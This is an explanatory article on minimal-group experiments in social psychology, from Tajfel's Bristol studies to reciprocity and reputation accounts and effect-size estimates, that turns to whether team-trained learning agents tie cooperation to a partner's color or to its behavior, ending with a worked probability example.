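# Minimal groups and arbitrary team labels: do trained agents cooperate by marker or by behavior?

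## What is a minimal group, and what did the first experiments find?

A minimal group is a group whose members share only an arbitrary label, with no history, contact or common interest. Social psychologists have studied such groups since about 1970, when Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that English schoolboys gave more money to boys who shared their label than to boys with a different one. A related question arises with artificial agents, programs that learn to play games alongside teammates and strangers in different colors. Such an agent may learn to cooperate with a color or with a way of behaving that happened to go with that color. Much of the later work uses methods and terms from the experiments on people.

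### How little does it take?

Tajfel was a Polish Jew who spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Germans and came home to find that none of his immediate family had survived. His colleague Michael Billig later said that the question behind the research was "How is genocide possible?", according to Age of the Sage's *minimal group paradigm, experiments, henri tajfel*. Tajfel took a small, testable part of that question and asked how little it takes before people treat members of another group worse than members of their own.

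One well-supported answer at the time was that hostility between groups requires a real conflict of interests. Muzafer Sherif, another social psychologist, had run summer camps in which he split boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups became hostile, and the hostility eased when they had to work together toward a goal that neither could reach alone. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) summarize the theory that grew out of this work by quoting the psychologist Donald Campbell: "real conflict of group interests causes intergroup conflict." They thought the evidence for the theory was strong but doubted that it was a complete explanation.

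Sherif's own records gave some reason to doubt that groups need a prize to compete for before they become hostile. Sachdev (1985), in *Power and Status in Majority-Minority Relations*, a doctoral thesis built on Tajfel's methods, retells an episode from one of the camps. Before the organized contests had begun, a group of boys called the Rattlers came within earshot of another group, the Eagles, playing on the ball field. The Rattlers' first reaction was to want to run them off and challenge them.

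The camp studies couldn't show whether dividing people into groups has any effect by itself. The boys in each group lived and played together, and they may simply have preferred the people they knew. A laboratory study by Ferguson and Kelley in 1964 had the same problem. Small groups worked on separate tasks in sight of each other, with nothing to win, and still rated their own group's products higher, but the members of each group had spent the session working together. To isolate the effect of the division, an experimenter has to remove acquaintance as well as competition. Tajfel was not the only researcher to think so. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas note in *Minimal Group Effect* that Rabbie and Horwitz had posed a similar question in 1969.

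### The dots and the booklets

Tajfel described his experiments for a general audience in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970). Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the full research paper, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, in 1971.

According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, sixty-four boys aged fourteen and fifteen took part in the first experiment. They were all in the same year and the same "house" (an internal division) of a Bristol school, so they already knew each other to some extent. They came to the laboratory in groups of eight. The experimenters flashed clusters of dots on a screen and asked each boy to estimate how many he had seen. They then told some boys that they were "overestimators" and others that they were "underestimators", supposedly based on their answers, but they had actually assigned the boys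 at random.

In the "neutral" condition, nothing suggested that either kind of estimating was better. In the "value" condition, the boys heard that one group had been more accurate than the other, which gave the labels a little prestige.

The boys then began what seemed to be a separate task. Each boy learned in private which group he belonged to, then worked alone through a booklet in which he divided money between two other boys. He knew each recipient only by a code number and a group label, such as "member number 51 of the X group". The boys were schoolmates, but he couldn't tell whether number 51 was his best friend or someone he disliked. He could never award money to himself, so none of his choices paid him directly.

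Each point was worth a tenth of a penny in real money. Tajfel wanted the decisions to have some consequence, so that a boy who favored his own group was doing more than expressing an opinion about it.

Each page showed a matrix with two rows of numbers, one for each recipient. The boy picked one column, which set both payments. One matrix in the first experiment had fourteen columns, ranging from −14 for the first recipient and 23 for the second to the exact reverse. Negative numbers were penalties. No column gave both recipients the same amount, and the closest to equal were the two middle columns, where one recipient lost one point and the other lost two.

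In these matrices, the two recipients were either both from the boy's own group (the in-group), both from the other group (the out-group), or one from each. The first two pairings work as a control because they show how a boy divides money when the label gives him no reason to prefer either recipient. In those cases, the choices gathered around the fairest point. When the pair was mixed, a large majority of the boys gave more to the in-group recipient.

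### One matrix, worked through

The first experiment showed that the boys favored their own group, but it couldn't show what their goal was. A boy might want his group to have as much as possible, or he might want it to have more than the other group. The fourteen-column matrices did not distinguish between these goals.

The second experiment used 48 boys and a new pretext. The boys looked at twelve paintings by two "foreign painters" and said which they preferred. The researchers then told each boy that he belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", after Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, but they had again assigned the groups at random. The matrices now had thirteen columns, and the middle one offered an equal split. One of these matrices is shown below, with the in-group boy in the top row. The last two lines are simple arithmetic and did not appear in the booklet.

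| | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group boy | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Out-group boy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| In-group lead | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Four strategies matter here. *Fairness*, or parity, means giving both recipients the same, so a fair boy picks 13/13. *Maximum joint profit* means making the total as large as possible, whoever gets it. That leads to 19/25, which totals 44 points. *Maximum in-group profit* means giving the in-group boy as much as possible. This also leads to 19/25, because 19 is the highest number in his row. *Maximum difference* means putting the in-group boy as far ahead of the out-group boy as possible, which leads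 to the opposite end, 7/1.

The last choice is odd if the aim is to help one's own group. A boy who picks 7/1 gives his fellow group member 7 points when he could have given him 19. Even the equal split would have given that member 6 more points. The in-group's only gain from 7/1 is a 6-point lead over the other group.

A single answer is hard to interpret. Someone who picks 13/13 may care about equality, or may feel drawn toward both ends and settle in the middle. The researchers partly addressed this by printing each matrix a second time with the groups reversed, so that the in-group boy received the bottom row. In the reversed version, the right-hand column gives 25 to the in-group boy and 19 to the out-group boy. This is the largest total, the largest in-group payment and the largest in-group lead, so only fairness still favors 13/13.

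The size of the shift in a boy's choice between the two versions measures how strongly the wish for a lead influences him. Researchers in this field call that influence "pull". A boy who cares only about joint profit, or only about in-group profit, goes to the far right both times, and a strictly fair boy stays in the middle both times. A boy who wants the biggest lead goes to the far left in the first version and to the far right in the second, a shift of twelve columns. A boy with a weaker wish for a lead might pick 10/7 in the first version and move six columns to the right in the second.

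This matrix still can't separate joint profit from in-group profit, since both lead to 19/25, but other matrices can. Sachdev describes the versions that later researchers used most. In one, the columns run from 19/1 (19 for the in-group boy, 1 for the out-group boy) to 7/25. Boys who favor the in-group, whether to maximize its profit or its lead over the out-group, move toward 19/1, while those who want the largest total move toward 7/25. In another, the columns run from 16/16 to 28/4 and the total is always 32, so a boy who favors the in-group gives up only fairness.

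### What the boys chose

By Sachdev's account, 85% of the boys in the first experiment and 72% in the second favored the in-group. These percentages don't measure how strongly each boy favored it. A boy who leaned slightly toward his own group counts the same as one who chose the end of the row that favored it most.

Tajfel and colleagues reported that maximum joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money, but maximum in-group profit did. Maximum difference had the clearest effect, even where it meant giving up other advantages. The experiments became famous for showing that when the boys had to choose between more money for their own group and a bigger lead over the other group, they tended to choose the lead.

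The boys did not all choose 7/1, because fairness influenced them too. Tajfel and Turner, reviewing the first decade of such studies, call fairness an influential strategy alongside favoritism. A boy who picks 11/9 shows both, since he gives his own group more than the other, but by a much smaller margin than he could. In-group favoritism here means treating in-group members better than out-group members, so it covers this mild case as well as the extreme one and doesn't require hostility.

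On some pages, both recipients belonged to the same group. Tajfel and Turner report that people came closer to the largest joint payoff when they divided money between two in-group members than between two out-group members, even though being generous to the out-group pair would have cost the in-group nothing. Several of the boys in the original experiments thought that maximizing the joint gain was the obvious thing to do, but most of the boys did something else.

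Tajfel wanted to know whether a division this trivial could produce favoritism. His experiments, on 112 boys of the same age in one English city, show that it can in some people under some conditions. The results don't show that everyone behaves this way, and they don't explain on their own why the boys did. Tajfel and his coworkers first attributed the favoritism to a general social norm about how to treat outsiders, but later gave up that explanation.

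### What makes the group minimal

Tajfel and Turner call these groups "purely cognitive", meaning that they exist only in the minds of the people the experimenter has sorted. The members never meet as a group, have no quarrel with the other group and nothing to compete with it for, and gain nothing personally by favoring their own. All they know about the groups is that they belong to one and that another exists.

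The first experiments did not fully meet that standard. In the value condition, one of the labels was complimentary. The pretexts also gave a boy in the Klee group reason to believe that the other Klee boys shared his taste in pictures. People tend to like those who resemble them, so he might have favored them because he thought they were similar to him, using the label only as a sign of that similarity.

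In 1973 Billig and Tajfel told people openly that they were assigned to groups by chance, as in a coin toss, so that nobody could suppose he had anything in common with the rest of his group. People still favored their own group. The study also compared the effect of these random groups with the effect of similarity when nobody mentioned groups, and Tajfel and Turner report that the random groups produced more discrimination. This is evidence against the idea that shared taste caused the favoritism in the painting experiment.

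Turner later relaxed a different part of the design, the rule against paying oneself, and had people divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous other. They kept relatively less when the other person came from their own minimal group than when that person came from the out-group. A label that had meant nothing a few minutes earlier had some effect even when favoring the in-group meant keeping less for oneself.

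Sachdev quotes Brown and colleagues, who wrote in 1980 that the method is defined by what the experimenter varies, the division into categories, and not by how responses are recorded. The matrices are therefore not part of the definition. A study that asks people to rate strangers or play a game with them can also be a minimal-group study if the label is arbitrary and nothing else separates the groups. This definition leaves room for experiments whose subjects are not people.

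### The same situation as a computer game

A made-up game can explain the few machine learning terms needed to describe those experiments. Two red players and two blue players move around a small maze and pick apples. A player can open a gate to help another player or block a corridor to get in their way.

An *agent* is a program that controls one of these players and chooses an action at each moment, such as stepping left or opening the gate. Its *observation* is the information it receives before it chooses, which might include the part of the maze around it and the positions and colors of nearby players. The color is a *marker*, a visible feature that shows which group a player belongs to but does not affect how that player acts, so a helpful red player goes on helping if an experimenter repaints it blue.

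The *reward* is a number that the game returns after an action, for example one point whenever anybody on the agent's team picks an apple. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions, such as "open the gate for red players" or "open the gate for players who have opened it for me". In practice, the rule is usually stored in the numerical settings of a neural network, not written in words, so researchers have to work it out by watching what the agent does.

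*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. The agent plays the game many times, and after each stretch of play, training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. This adjustment does not take into account why an action led to reward. If the red players in training are also the ones who open gates, both of the rules in the last paragraph earn apples.

The boys in Bristol saw each recipient's code number and group label but never saw the recipient do anything, so any difference in how they treated the two groups had to come from the label. The label's effect is harder to isolate in the maze, where an agent sees both colors and behavior.

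A *language model* takes part in the game differently. It is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues, and it writes by predicting one small piece at a time. A *prompt* is the text it is given to respond to. An experimenter might tell the model in a prompt that it is on the red team, that a blue player is waiting at the gate, and that it must answer "open" or "leave shut". The prompt serves as the observation and the answer as the action. The model may never have played the game before, but it was trained on many sentences about teams, rivals and loyalty.

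## Why do people favor a meaningless group, and how strong is the effect?

The boys in Bristol could not award money to themselves, but each could receive money from the other boys. A boy might have favored his own group because he felt attached to it, or because he expected its other members to favor him. Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Someone can expect favors without caring about belonging to the group, as long as they have some idea of who tends to help whom.

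### What could produce the favoritism?

In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) divide explanations for this favoritism into those based on preferences (what people want to happen to members of each group) and those based on beliefs (what people expect those members to do).

The best-known preference account is *social identity theory*, which Tajfel and Turner developed after the first experiments. A social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group, including the value and emotion they attach to membership. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others. Outside the laboratory, someone in a low-status group can try to leave it or choose a different standard of comparison. The boys in the experiments could do neither. A boy in the Klee group could put it ahead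 only by awarding it more points, which would explain why some boys gave up money to get a bigger lead. The theory predicts that people will favor the in-group even when nobody can repay them, and that those who identify with it most will favor it most.

*Self-categorization theory*, which Turner and colleagues developed later, puts less weight on self-esteem. In some situations people see themselves as interchangeable members of a category ("a Klee person") rather than as individuals, and then other members' interests feel partly like their own. Which category matters depends on its *salience*, or how prominent it is in the person's mind at that moment. Favoritism should therefore shift when an experimenter draws attention to a different category. Everett and colleagues cite three experiments by Kramer and Brewer in which people drew points from a shared pool. Participants cooperated most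 when the experimenters emphasized a larger group that included everyone. Expected reciprocity could also explain this result, since people who see themselves as part of a larger group may expect cooperation from more people.

Rabbie, Schot and Visser made the main argument for a belief account. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, they objected that Tajfel's groups shared more than a label, because each boy's earnings depended on the other boys' choices. A boy who expected his own group to favor him therefore had a selfish reason to favor it in return. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues extended this argument into a theory called *bounded generalized reciprocity*, in which people expect help from their group in general, not necessarily from the person they helped. Generosity within the group earns them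 a reputation that brings help later. The theory predicts that favoritism will disappear when people can see that it will earn them nothing.

Another possible explanation is that humans evolved to track *coalitions*, meaning who is allied with whom. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides argued in 2001 that people notice race largely because it is often a cue to alliance. Their participants read an argument between members of two teams and then tried to remember who had said what. People who sort speakers by race tend to mix up speakers of the same race. When shirt color showed which team each speaker belonged to, participants made far fewer of these errors. On this view, a new label affects people quickly because they treat it as a possible sign of alliance. The theory needs a further assumption to predict that people will pay their allies more, because it only explains why they notice alliances.

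The explanation most damaging to the experiments is that participants were complying with what they thought the experimenter wanted. Someone who has just been told he belongs to the Klee group, and then sees only a group label for each recipient, may conclude that he is meant to use the label.

### Taking away the payback

If people favor their group because they expect something back, removing the return should remove the favoritism. Everett and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Karp, Yamagishi and others that repeated Tajfel's matrices in two versions. Participants received either whatever the others allocated to them, as in Tajfel's study, or a fixed sum. They favored their own group only when their payment depended on the others' allocations. Attachment to the group doesn't easily explain this, because the fixed payment didn't change who belonged to which group.

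Other experimenters changed what participants could expect in return. Gaertner and Insko varied whether participants would receive a reward and whether the other person handing out rewards came from their group. Participants favored the in-group only when their own reward depended on an in-group member. Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn gave participants false reports of how others had treated them in earlier rounds. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, participants favored the in-group more when they believed it had favored them, and stopped favoring it when they believed the out-group had favored them.

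The last result suggests that people can quickly replace expectations based on a label with information about behavior. It doesn't explain why they expect more from the in-group before they have any information.

### The common-knowledge test

Yamagishi and his colleagues found a way to change expectations without changing the groups or the payments. In the *common-knowledge* condition, both players know which group each belongs to. In the *private-knowledge* condition, the person allocating the money knows both labels, and also knows that the partner does not know the allocator's label.

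Suppose that Aiko is in the Klee group and learns that her partner is too. If she gives generously because she identifies with Klee people, her partner's ignorance shouldn't matter, since she is still dealing with a fellow member. If she gives because she expects Klee people to look after each other, it matters a great deal. Her partner can't favor her for being in the Klee group without knowing that she is in it. The explanations therefore make different predictions about the private condition:

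| Explanation | Favoritism when the partner does not know the allocator's group |
|---|---|
| Social identity | Remains |
| Self-categorization | Remains, if the category is still salient |
| Expected reciprocity | Disappears |
| Coalition tracking | Unclear without a further assumption |
| Compliance with the experimenter | Remains, since the allocator sees the same labels |

In *Social exchange and solidarity*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2009) ran the test with 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University, in same-sex sessions of eight. They divided the students into Klee and Kandinsky groups by taste in paintings. Each student then played six rounds of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if they cooperate than if they are both selfish. In every round, both players received 100 yen and decided how much to give to the other, and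 the experimenters doubled whatever they gave. Two players who gave everything would each end the round with 200 yen, and two who gave nothing would each keep 100. A player who gave nothing to a partner who gave everything would end it with 300.

In two of the six rounds, which serve as a baseline, the students did not know their partner's group. Under common knowledge, women gave in-group partners about 10 yen more than the baseline, and men gave them about 14 yen more. Both gave out-group partners roughly the baseline amount. Under private knowledge, the women did not favor their group.

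Yamagishi and Mifune also asked the students how much they expected each partner to give. Both men and women expected considerably more from the in-group than from the out-group with common knowledge, but about the same from each with private knowledge. Women favored the in-group only when they expected more from it, as the reciprocity theory predicts.

The men also expected nothing extra from an in-group partner who did not know they shared a group, but they still gave that partner more than they gave an out-group partner. Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted this because they suspected that men have an evolved psychology for coalitions and that earlier studies had missed it by mixing the sexes. They saw the finding as support for this idea. The result is a problem for the view that expected reciprocity explains all in-group favoritism, but it comes from 68 men at one university. The statistical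 test also could not show whether the men's favoritism was weaker when the partner did not know they shared a group.

In a prisoner's dilemma, it can be unclear why people give, because both players act and each may be responding to what they expect the other to do. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, therefore used a *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum and the other receives a share. They compared their own theory with Brent Simpson's model, in which sharing a group makes people less greedy toward each other. Simpson's model predicts favoritism in both knowledge conditions, because the dictator is dealing with an in-group member either way. The dictators favored the in-group only under common knowledge.

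Yamagishi argued that people are generous within their group by default, because in ordinary life losing one's good name in the group is worse than being unnecessarily kind now and then. They stop only when something makes it clear that their reputation is not at stake. This would explain why a dictator favors the in-group when everyone knows the labels, even though the recipient in a dictator game can't repay anybody.

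If that is right, a hint that someone is watching should bring the favoritism back. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010) tested this in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, using recipients who did not know the allocator's group. Allocators had 900 yen to divide. To convince them that their group would stay secret, the experimenters had them peel the sticker showing it off the decision sheet before the sheet went to the recipient. In the first experiment, every allocator's computer screen showed a drawing of a kabuki actor's eyes, and 64% split the money equally with an in-group recipient, compared with 43% for an out-group recipient. A second experiment, with 142 students, compared screens with and without the eyes and found favoritism only with them. This result fits the reputation account but is weak evidence by itself, because the difference between the two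 kinds of screen only just reached statistical significance.

Two studies tested whether favoritism is related to how much a person worries about their reputation. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, tested 92 non-students and again found favoritism only under common knowledge. It was stronger among people who were more afraid of being judged badly. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022), in *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism*, found a similar link among 176 people when reputation was at stake and none when choices were anonymous, although their games were hypothetical.

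### Does the test defeat the identity explanation?

A defender of the identity view could say that the private condition makes the group feel less real, because a partner who doesn't know that we are in the same group hardly seems like a fellow member. The second eyes experiment partly answers this objection. Participants identified slightly more with their own group than with the other (4.51 against 4.21 on a nine-point scale), but this was not enough to make those without eyes on the screen give their own group more money. The difference was small, however, and Mifune and colleagues measured it before the allocators learned what their partner knew.

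Favoritism works differently in groups that people care about. Everett and colleagues describe a dictator game by Ockenfels and Werner that used real university groups. Participants gave more to the in-group even when the recipient didn't know their group, and the difference grew when the recipient did know. Mifune and colleagues themselves cite a 2003 experiment in which changing what people knew had no effect in groups that had interacted face to face. Expected reciprocity explains the effect of a new, arbitrary label well, but it explains less once the members of a group have met or have a history together.

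Participants in minimal-group studies know that they are in an experiment and may favor their group because the study seems to call for it. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of several famous experiments in social psychology, points out that these studies remove the usual grounds for dividing things, such as merit, need and past favors, and leave matrices that emphasize the contrast between groups. But the women in the 2009 experiment saw the same labels in both conditions and stopped favoring their group when the partner lacked a piece of information. Stressing the partner's ignorance could, however, itself be a hint about what to do.

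Evidence on timing makes compliance less likely as the main cause. Maeda and Hashimoto (2020), in *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, varied how participants made their decisions in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Those who answered intuitively favored the in-group, but those who had to think first did not. People trying to guess an experimenter's purpose should do it at least as well with time to think. Compliance may still enlarge the effect in some studies, particularly those using the matrices. The critique's other objection, that everyday decisions draw on much richer information, is harder to dismiss.

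### How large is the effect?

The best overall estimate comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies. It found an average difference of d = 0.32 between how people treated in-group and out-group members. Here *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual decisions vary. If decisions follow a bell curve, d = 0.32 means that a randomly chosen decision about an in-group member is more generous than one about an out-group member about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

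The average covers natural groups as well as experimental ones, so it isn't an estimate for minimal groups alone. It also hides differences between designs:

| Study and design | Size of favoritism (d) |
|---|---|
| Balliet and colleagues, all studies | 0.32 |
| Balliet and colleagues, games where players' outcomes depend on each other | 0.42 |
| Balliet and colleagues, games where they do not, such as dictator games | 0.19 |
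| Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), common knowledge | 0.68 (men), 0.59 (women) |
| Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), private knowledge | 0.46 (men), 0.00 (women) |

The effect is more than twice as large in games where people can gain from each other's cooperation as in dictator games, where it is 0.19. Balliet and colleagues also found it stronger when both players know the labels. Both findings favor the reciprocity account. The 0.19 is better read as an upper limit on what identity contributes in dictator games than as the exact amount, as it is sometimes taken, because people in those games can still care about their reputation.

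Chen and Li's 2009 experiments, widely cited in economics, used several simple games to estimate how much people care about another person's payoff, and whether that depends on the other person's group. Everett and colleagues report that the participants gave 47% more in charitable redistributions to in-group members than to out-group members. They were also 19% more likely to reward an in-group member for good behavior, and they minded less when an in-group member earned more than they did. These percentages are relative differences, so they can't be compared directly with the values of d, and a 47% difference may still be small in absolute terms.

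A newer challenge comes from experiments in which nobody was assigned to a group. Deschrijver and Ramsey's *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025) reports seven preregistered experiments (with the analysis planned in advance) with more than 1,400 people. Participants divided resources unequally depending on whether another person was the same or different in some incidental respect. In the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), the researchers suggest that noticing a difference produces a small feeling of conflict, while noticing sameness feels good.

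Some of the favoritism that researchers have attributed to group identity may be a reaction to similarity. Billig and Tajfel's 1973 study suggests that similarity doesn't explain all of it, since random groups produced more discrimination there than similarity did without groups. But two people who get the same result from a coin toss are also similar in that one respect. To measure how much each factor contributes, an experiment has to vary the group label and the similarity separately.

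### Where is it weak or absent?

Children show the effect, but not in every task. *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* describes experiments in Singapore in which children divided items between an in-group and an out-group recipient. Most children gave one item to each when there were two, but they tended to give a third item, which they couldn't split, to the in-group child. A study that offered only even numbers of items would have found almost no favoritism in the same children.

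Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, studied children of different racial backgrounds. They found the minimal-group effect in the sample as a whole and no significant differences between racial groups in the main analysis. However, in exploratory analyses, which are better for suggesting ideas than for confirming them, they found the effect in some groups, including White children, but not in Black children. A child's bias toward a minimal group was also unrelated to that child's racial preferences, which is a reason not to treat the laboratory effect as a small-scale model of racial prejudice.

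The evidence on culture is mixed. *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children* notes that researchers have linked collectivism, the tendency to put the group ahead of the individual, with both more and less minimal-group bias in adults. People in collectivist cultures may value cooperation within groups more, or their existing groups may be so stable that a new one means little to them. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, which looked at in-group favoritism in general, found it in every country studied, though its strength varied substantially.

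The project most likely to settle the question for minimal groups is unfinished. In *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run the same study in many countries, plans to test more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. It aims to compare bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a cousin and toward a fellow citizen. By October 2025, the laboratories had data from over 19,000 participants in 31 countries, according to the network's *October News from the Accelerator* (2025). By February 2026, the lead team had begun its analysis and a new round of data collection was under way, according to the network's *2026-February* (2026).

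### Liking "us" or disliking "them"?

Tajfel's boys often chose a larger lead over the other group instead of more money for their own. This suggests a wish to hold the other group down, but the experiment can't confirm it. Each option set both groups' payments at once, and there was no unlabeled recipient to show what a boy would have given a neutral person.

In Yamagishi and Mifune's 2009 experiment, students gave more to the in-group than to a stranger of unknown group, and gave the out-group about the same as the stranger. Even men in the private-knowledge condition gave the out-group only slightly less than the stranger, a difference well within chance. Students who gave more to the in-group also tended, if anything, to give more to the out-group, whereas hostility toward the out-group would predict the reverse.

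Halevy and colleagues separated the motives in another way, using a game that Everett and colleagues describe. Each player can keep money or put it into either of two pools. The first pool benefits every member of the player's group and doesn't affect the out-group. The second gives the player's group the same benefit but also takes money from each member of the out-group, so hurting the out-group costs the player nothing extra. Most participants preferred the harmless pool, even after the groups had been in conflict.

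Balliet and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the studies they collected, and an experiment on gossip fits it. *Biases in cultural transmission of information* (2026) found that minimal group membership biased how people passed on positive and neutral traits of in-group and out-group members, but found no significant difference for negative traits.

Everett and colleagues think that dislike of the out-group also plays some part in favoritism, and they review work in which people take pleasure in an out-group's misfortunes. The main evidence for this view comes from rivalries with a history. Dislike is a plausible motive between rival nations or football clubs, but there is little sign of it between people who learned their labels ten minutes earlier, although the person in the out-group receives less whatever the motive.

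### Which explanations need a motive?

Social identity theory assumes that people care how their group compares with others because the comparison affects how they feel about themselves. Self-categorization theory assumes less, but it still requires people to have a self-image that can expand to include the group, and to tend to treat its members' interests as their own.

In the expected reciprocity account, people favor their group because they want good outcomes for themselves and expect others with their label to treat them better. They don't need to feel attached to the group. Compliance is similar, except that the expectation is about what the experimenter wants. In Deschrijver and Ramsey's account, people react more favorably to those who seem the same as them, which requires neither a group motive nor an expectation about anyone's behavior. Coalition tracking assumes an inherited readiness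 to look for alliances, although people could learn from experience which markers signal an alliance.

Yamagishi and his colleagues think that evolution shaped the expectation of reciprocity. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues that the effects of minimal groups can't come from rich social learning, because people have had no chance to learn anything about a newly invented group. He takes this as evidence that humans have a strong predisposition toward favoritism from early in life. His argument rules out learning about that particular group, but a child could still learn from families, classrooms and teams that people on the same side help each other, and then apply that general lesson to a new label.

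It is hard to separate these possibilities in experiments on people, because even preschoolers have years of experience with groups. Simulated learners can start with none. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (2025) uses them to examine whether in-group behavior can arise from ordinary learning, with familiarity as one possible cause.

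## How could team training tie cooperation to a color?

A program with no prior experience of groups can learn to treat them differently because, in most team games, a player's color predicts whether helping that player will earn the program a reward. For example, a red agent training in the apple-picking maze described earlier might earn a point whenever either red player picks an apple.

When the agent happens to open the gate for its red teammate, the teammate reaches the apples and the red team scores. When it opens the gate for a blue player, the blue player takes apples that the red team could have had. Over thousands of games, training makes the agent more likely to open the gate for red players and less likely to for blue ones.

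The other players are learning too. The red teammate earns the same points as the agent, so it learns to open gates for the agent, while the blue players learn to block corridors. Color and behavior are therefore *confounded*, meaning they occur together so regularly in training that you can't tell from the data which one the agent relies on. It may have learned "open for red players" or "open for players who have helped me".

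| Player at the gate | "Open for red players" | "Open for players who have helped me" | Appears in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful red | Open | Open | Yes |
| Obstructive blue | Leave shut | Leave shut | Yes |
| Obstructive red | Open | Leave shut | No |
| Helpful blue | Leave shut | Open | No |

The two rules lead to the same choices with every player the agent meets in training, so they earn the same reward. Their choices differ only with players the agent doesn't meet in training. An agent with the color rule shows *marker-keyed cooperation*, which changes when only the partner's marker changes. An agent with the other rule shows *behavior-keyed cooperation*, which changes when only the partner's behavior changes.

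Many other rules for identifying a teammate fit the same training games. In Pommerman, a bomb-laying game proposed as a test for learning agents (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), teammates always start in opposite corners of the board, so an agent that remembered where everybody started could pick out its teammate without using a label or watching what anyone did.

Sharing a reward also makes it harder to learn about a partner's behavior. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that a team reward is a single number, which can't show whose action earned it. If the red teammate stands idle while the agent picks apples, both still receive the points. The agent can also see a partner's color at once, but to judge the partner by its behavior, the agent has to wait for it to act and then remember what it did. At the first gate of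 a game, the agent can already apply the color rule but hasn't yet seen any behavior to judge, so the color rule may earn slightly more.

### When is it a mistake to go by color?

In an ordinary team game, an agent's reward depends on team membership, and color shows who is on which team. The red agent gains when red players pick apples, even if its teammate is clumsy or unhelpful, and it gains nothing from a blue player's apples, however helpful that player is, so ignoring color would be a mistake. But if an experimenter repaints the players without changing who shares the points, an agent that goes by color will help the wrong players.

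In other games, the marker only correlates with behavior. Suppose each player keeps its own apples, and opening a gate for another player benefits the opener only if the other later returns the favor. If red players usually return it and blue players usually don't, color is a sensible basis for a first guess about a stranger. This is *statistical discrimination*, which means judging an individual by a visible feature because that feature predicted quality in past experience. Yamagishi similarly explains human favoritism by expected reciprocity. Relying on color becomes a mistake when the agent has seen enough of a player's behavior to judge by that instead, or when the correlation no longer holds. Even when relying on color benefits the agent on average, it excludes the blue players who would have returned the favor.

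An agent can also come to favor a color that predicts nothing about behavior, because it has had more practice with partners of that color. Suppose red and blue players behave alike, but the agent has played 900 games with red partners and only 100 with blue ones. It may have learned to work more smoothly with red partners than with blue partners who do exactly the same things. Favoring red is then a mistake, because a blue stranger is just as likely to be a good partner. But if the groups have different habits, such as red players passing on the left in corridors and blue players passing on the right, the agent can use color to coordinate. Experiments on uninformative color therefore have to make sure that partners of both colors behave the same way.

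### How much should a color count?

If color correlates with behavior, we can use probability to calculate how much weight to give it. Suppose that half of all players are helpful and half are obstructive, and that 95% of helpful players are red and 95% of obstructive players are blue. The odds that a blue player is obstructive are then 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Suppose also that the agent can watch how a player behaves in a corridor, and that this cue is right 80% of the time. One friendly act then multiplies the odds that the player is helpful by 80/20, or 4.

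If we take the natural logarithm of the odds, independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. The color has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94, and each behavioral cue has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39. If a blue player does two friendly things, the evidence in its favor comes to 2.77, which is less than 2.94, so the best guess is still that it is obstructive, though with a probability of only 54%. A third friendly act raises the total to 4.16, and the probability that the player is helpful is then 77%.

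An agent that keeps the gate shut after two friendly acts may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly, but if it still keeps the gate shut after three, it is giving color too much weight, unless opening the gate to the wrong player is especially harmful. The sum is also valid only if the cues are independent. If a player stepped aside twice because it was walking that way anyway, the two acts count for less than 2.77.

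The more reliable the color is, the more contrary behavior it takes to outweigh it. It takes four contrary cues when the color is 99% accurate and five when it is 99.9% accurate. If the color is always right, no number of cues is enough, because every blue player who did something friendly in training still turned out to be obstructive.

The same numbers show how little an agent may gain by learning to read behavior. An agent that goes by color alone judges 95% of players correctly. One that also sees three behavioral cues, and overrules the color only when all three contradict it, gets 96.8% right:

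0.95 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.968

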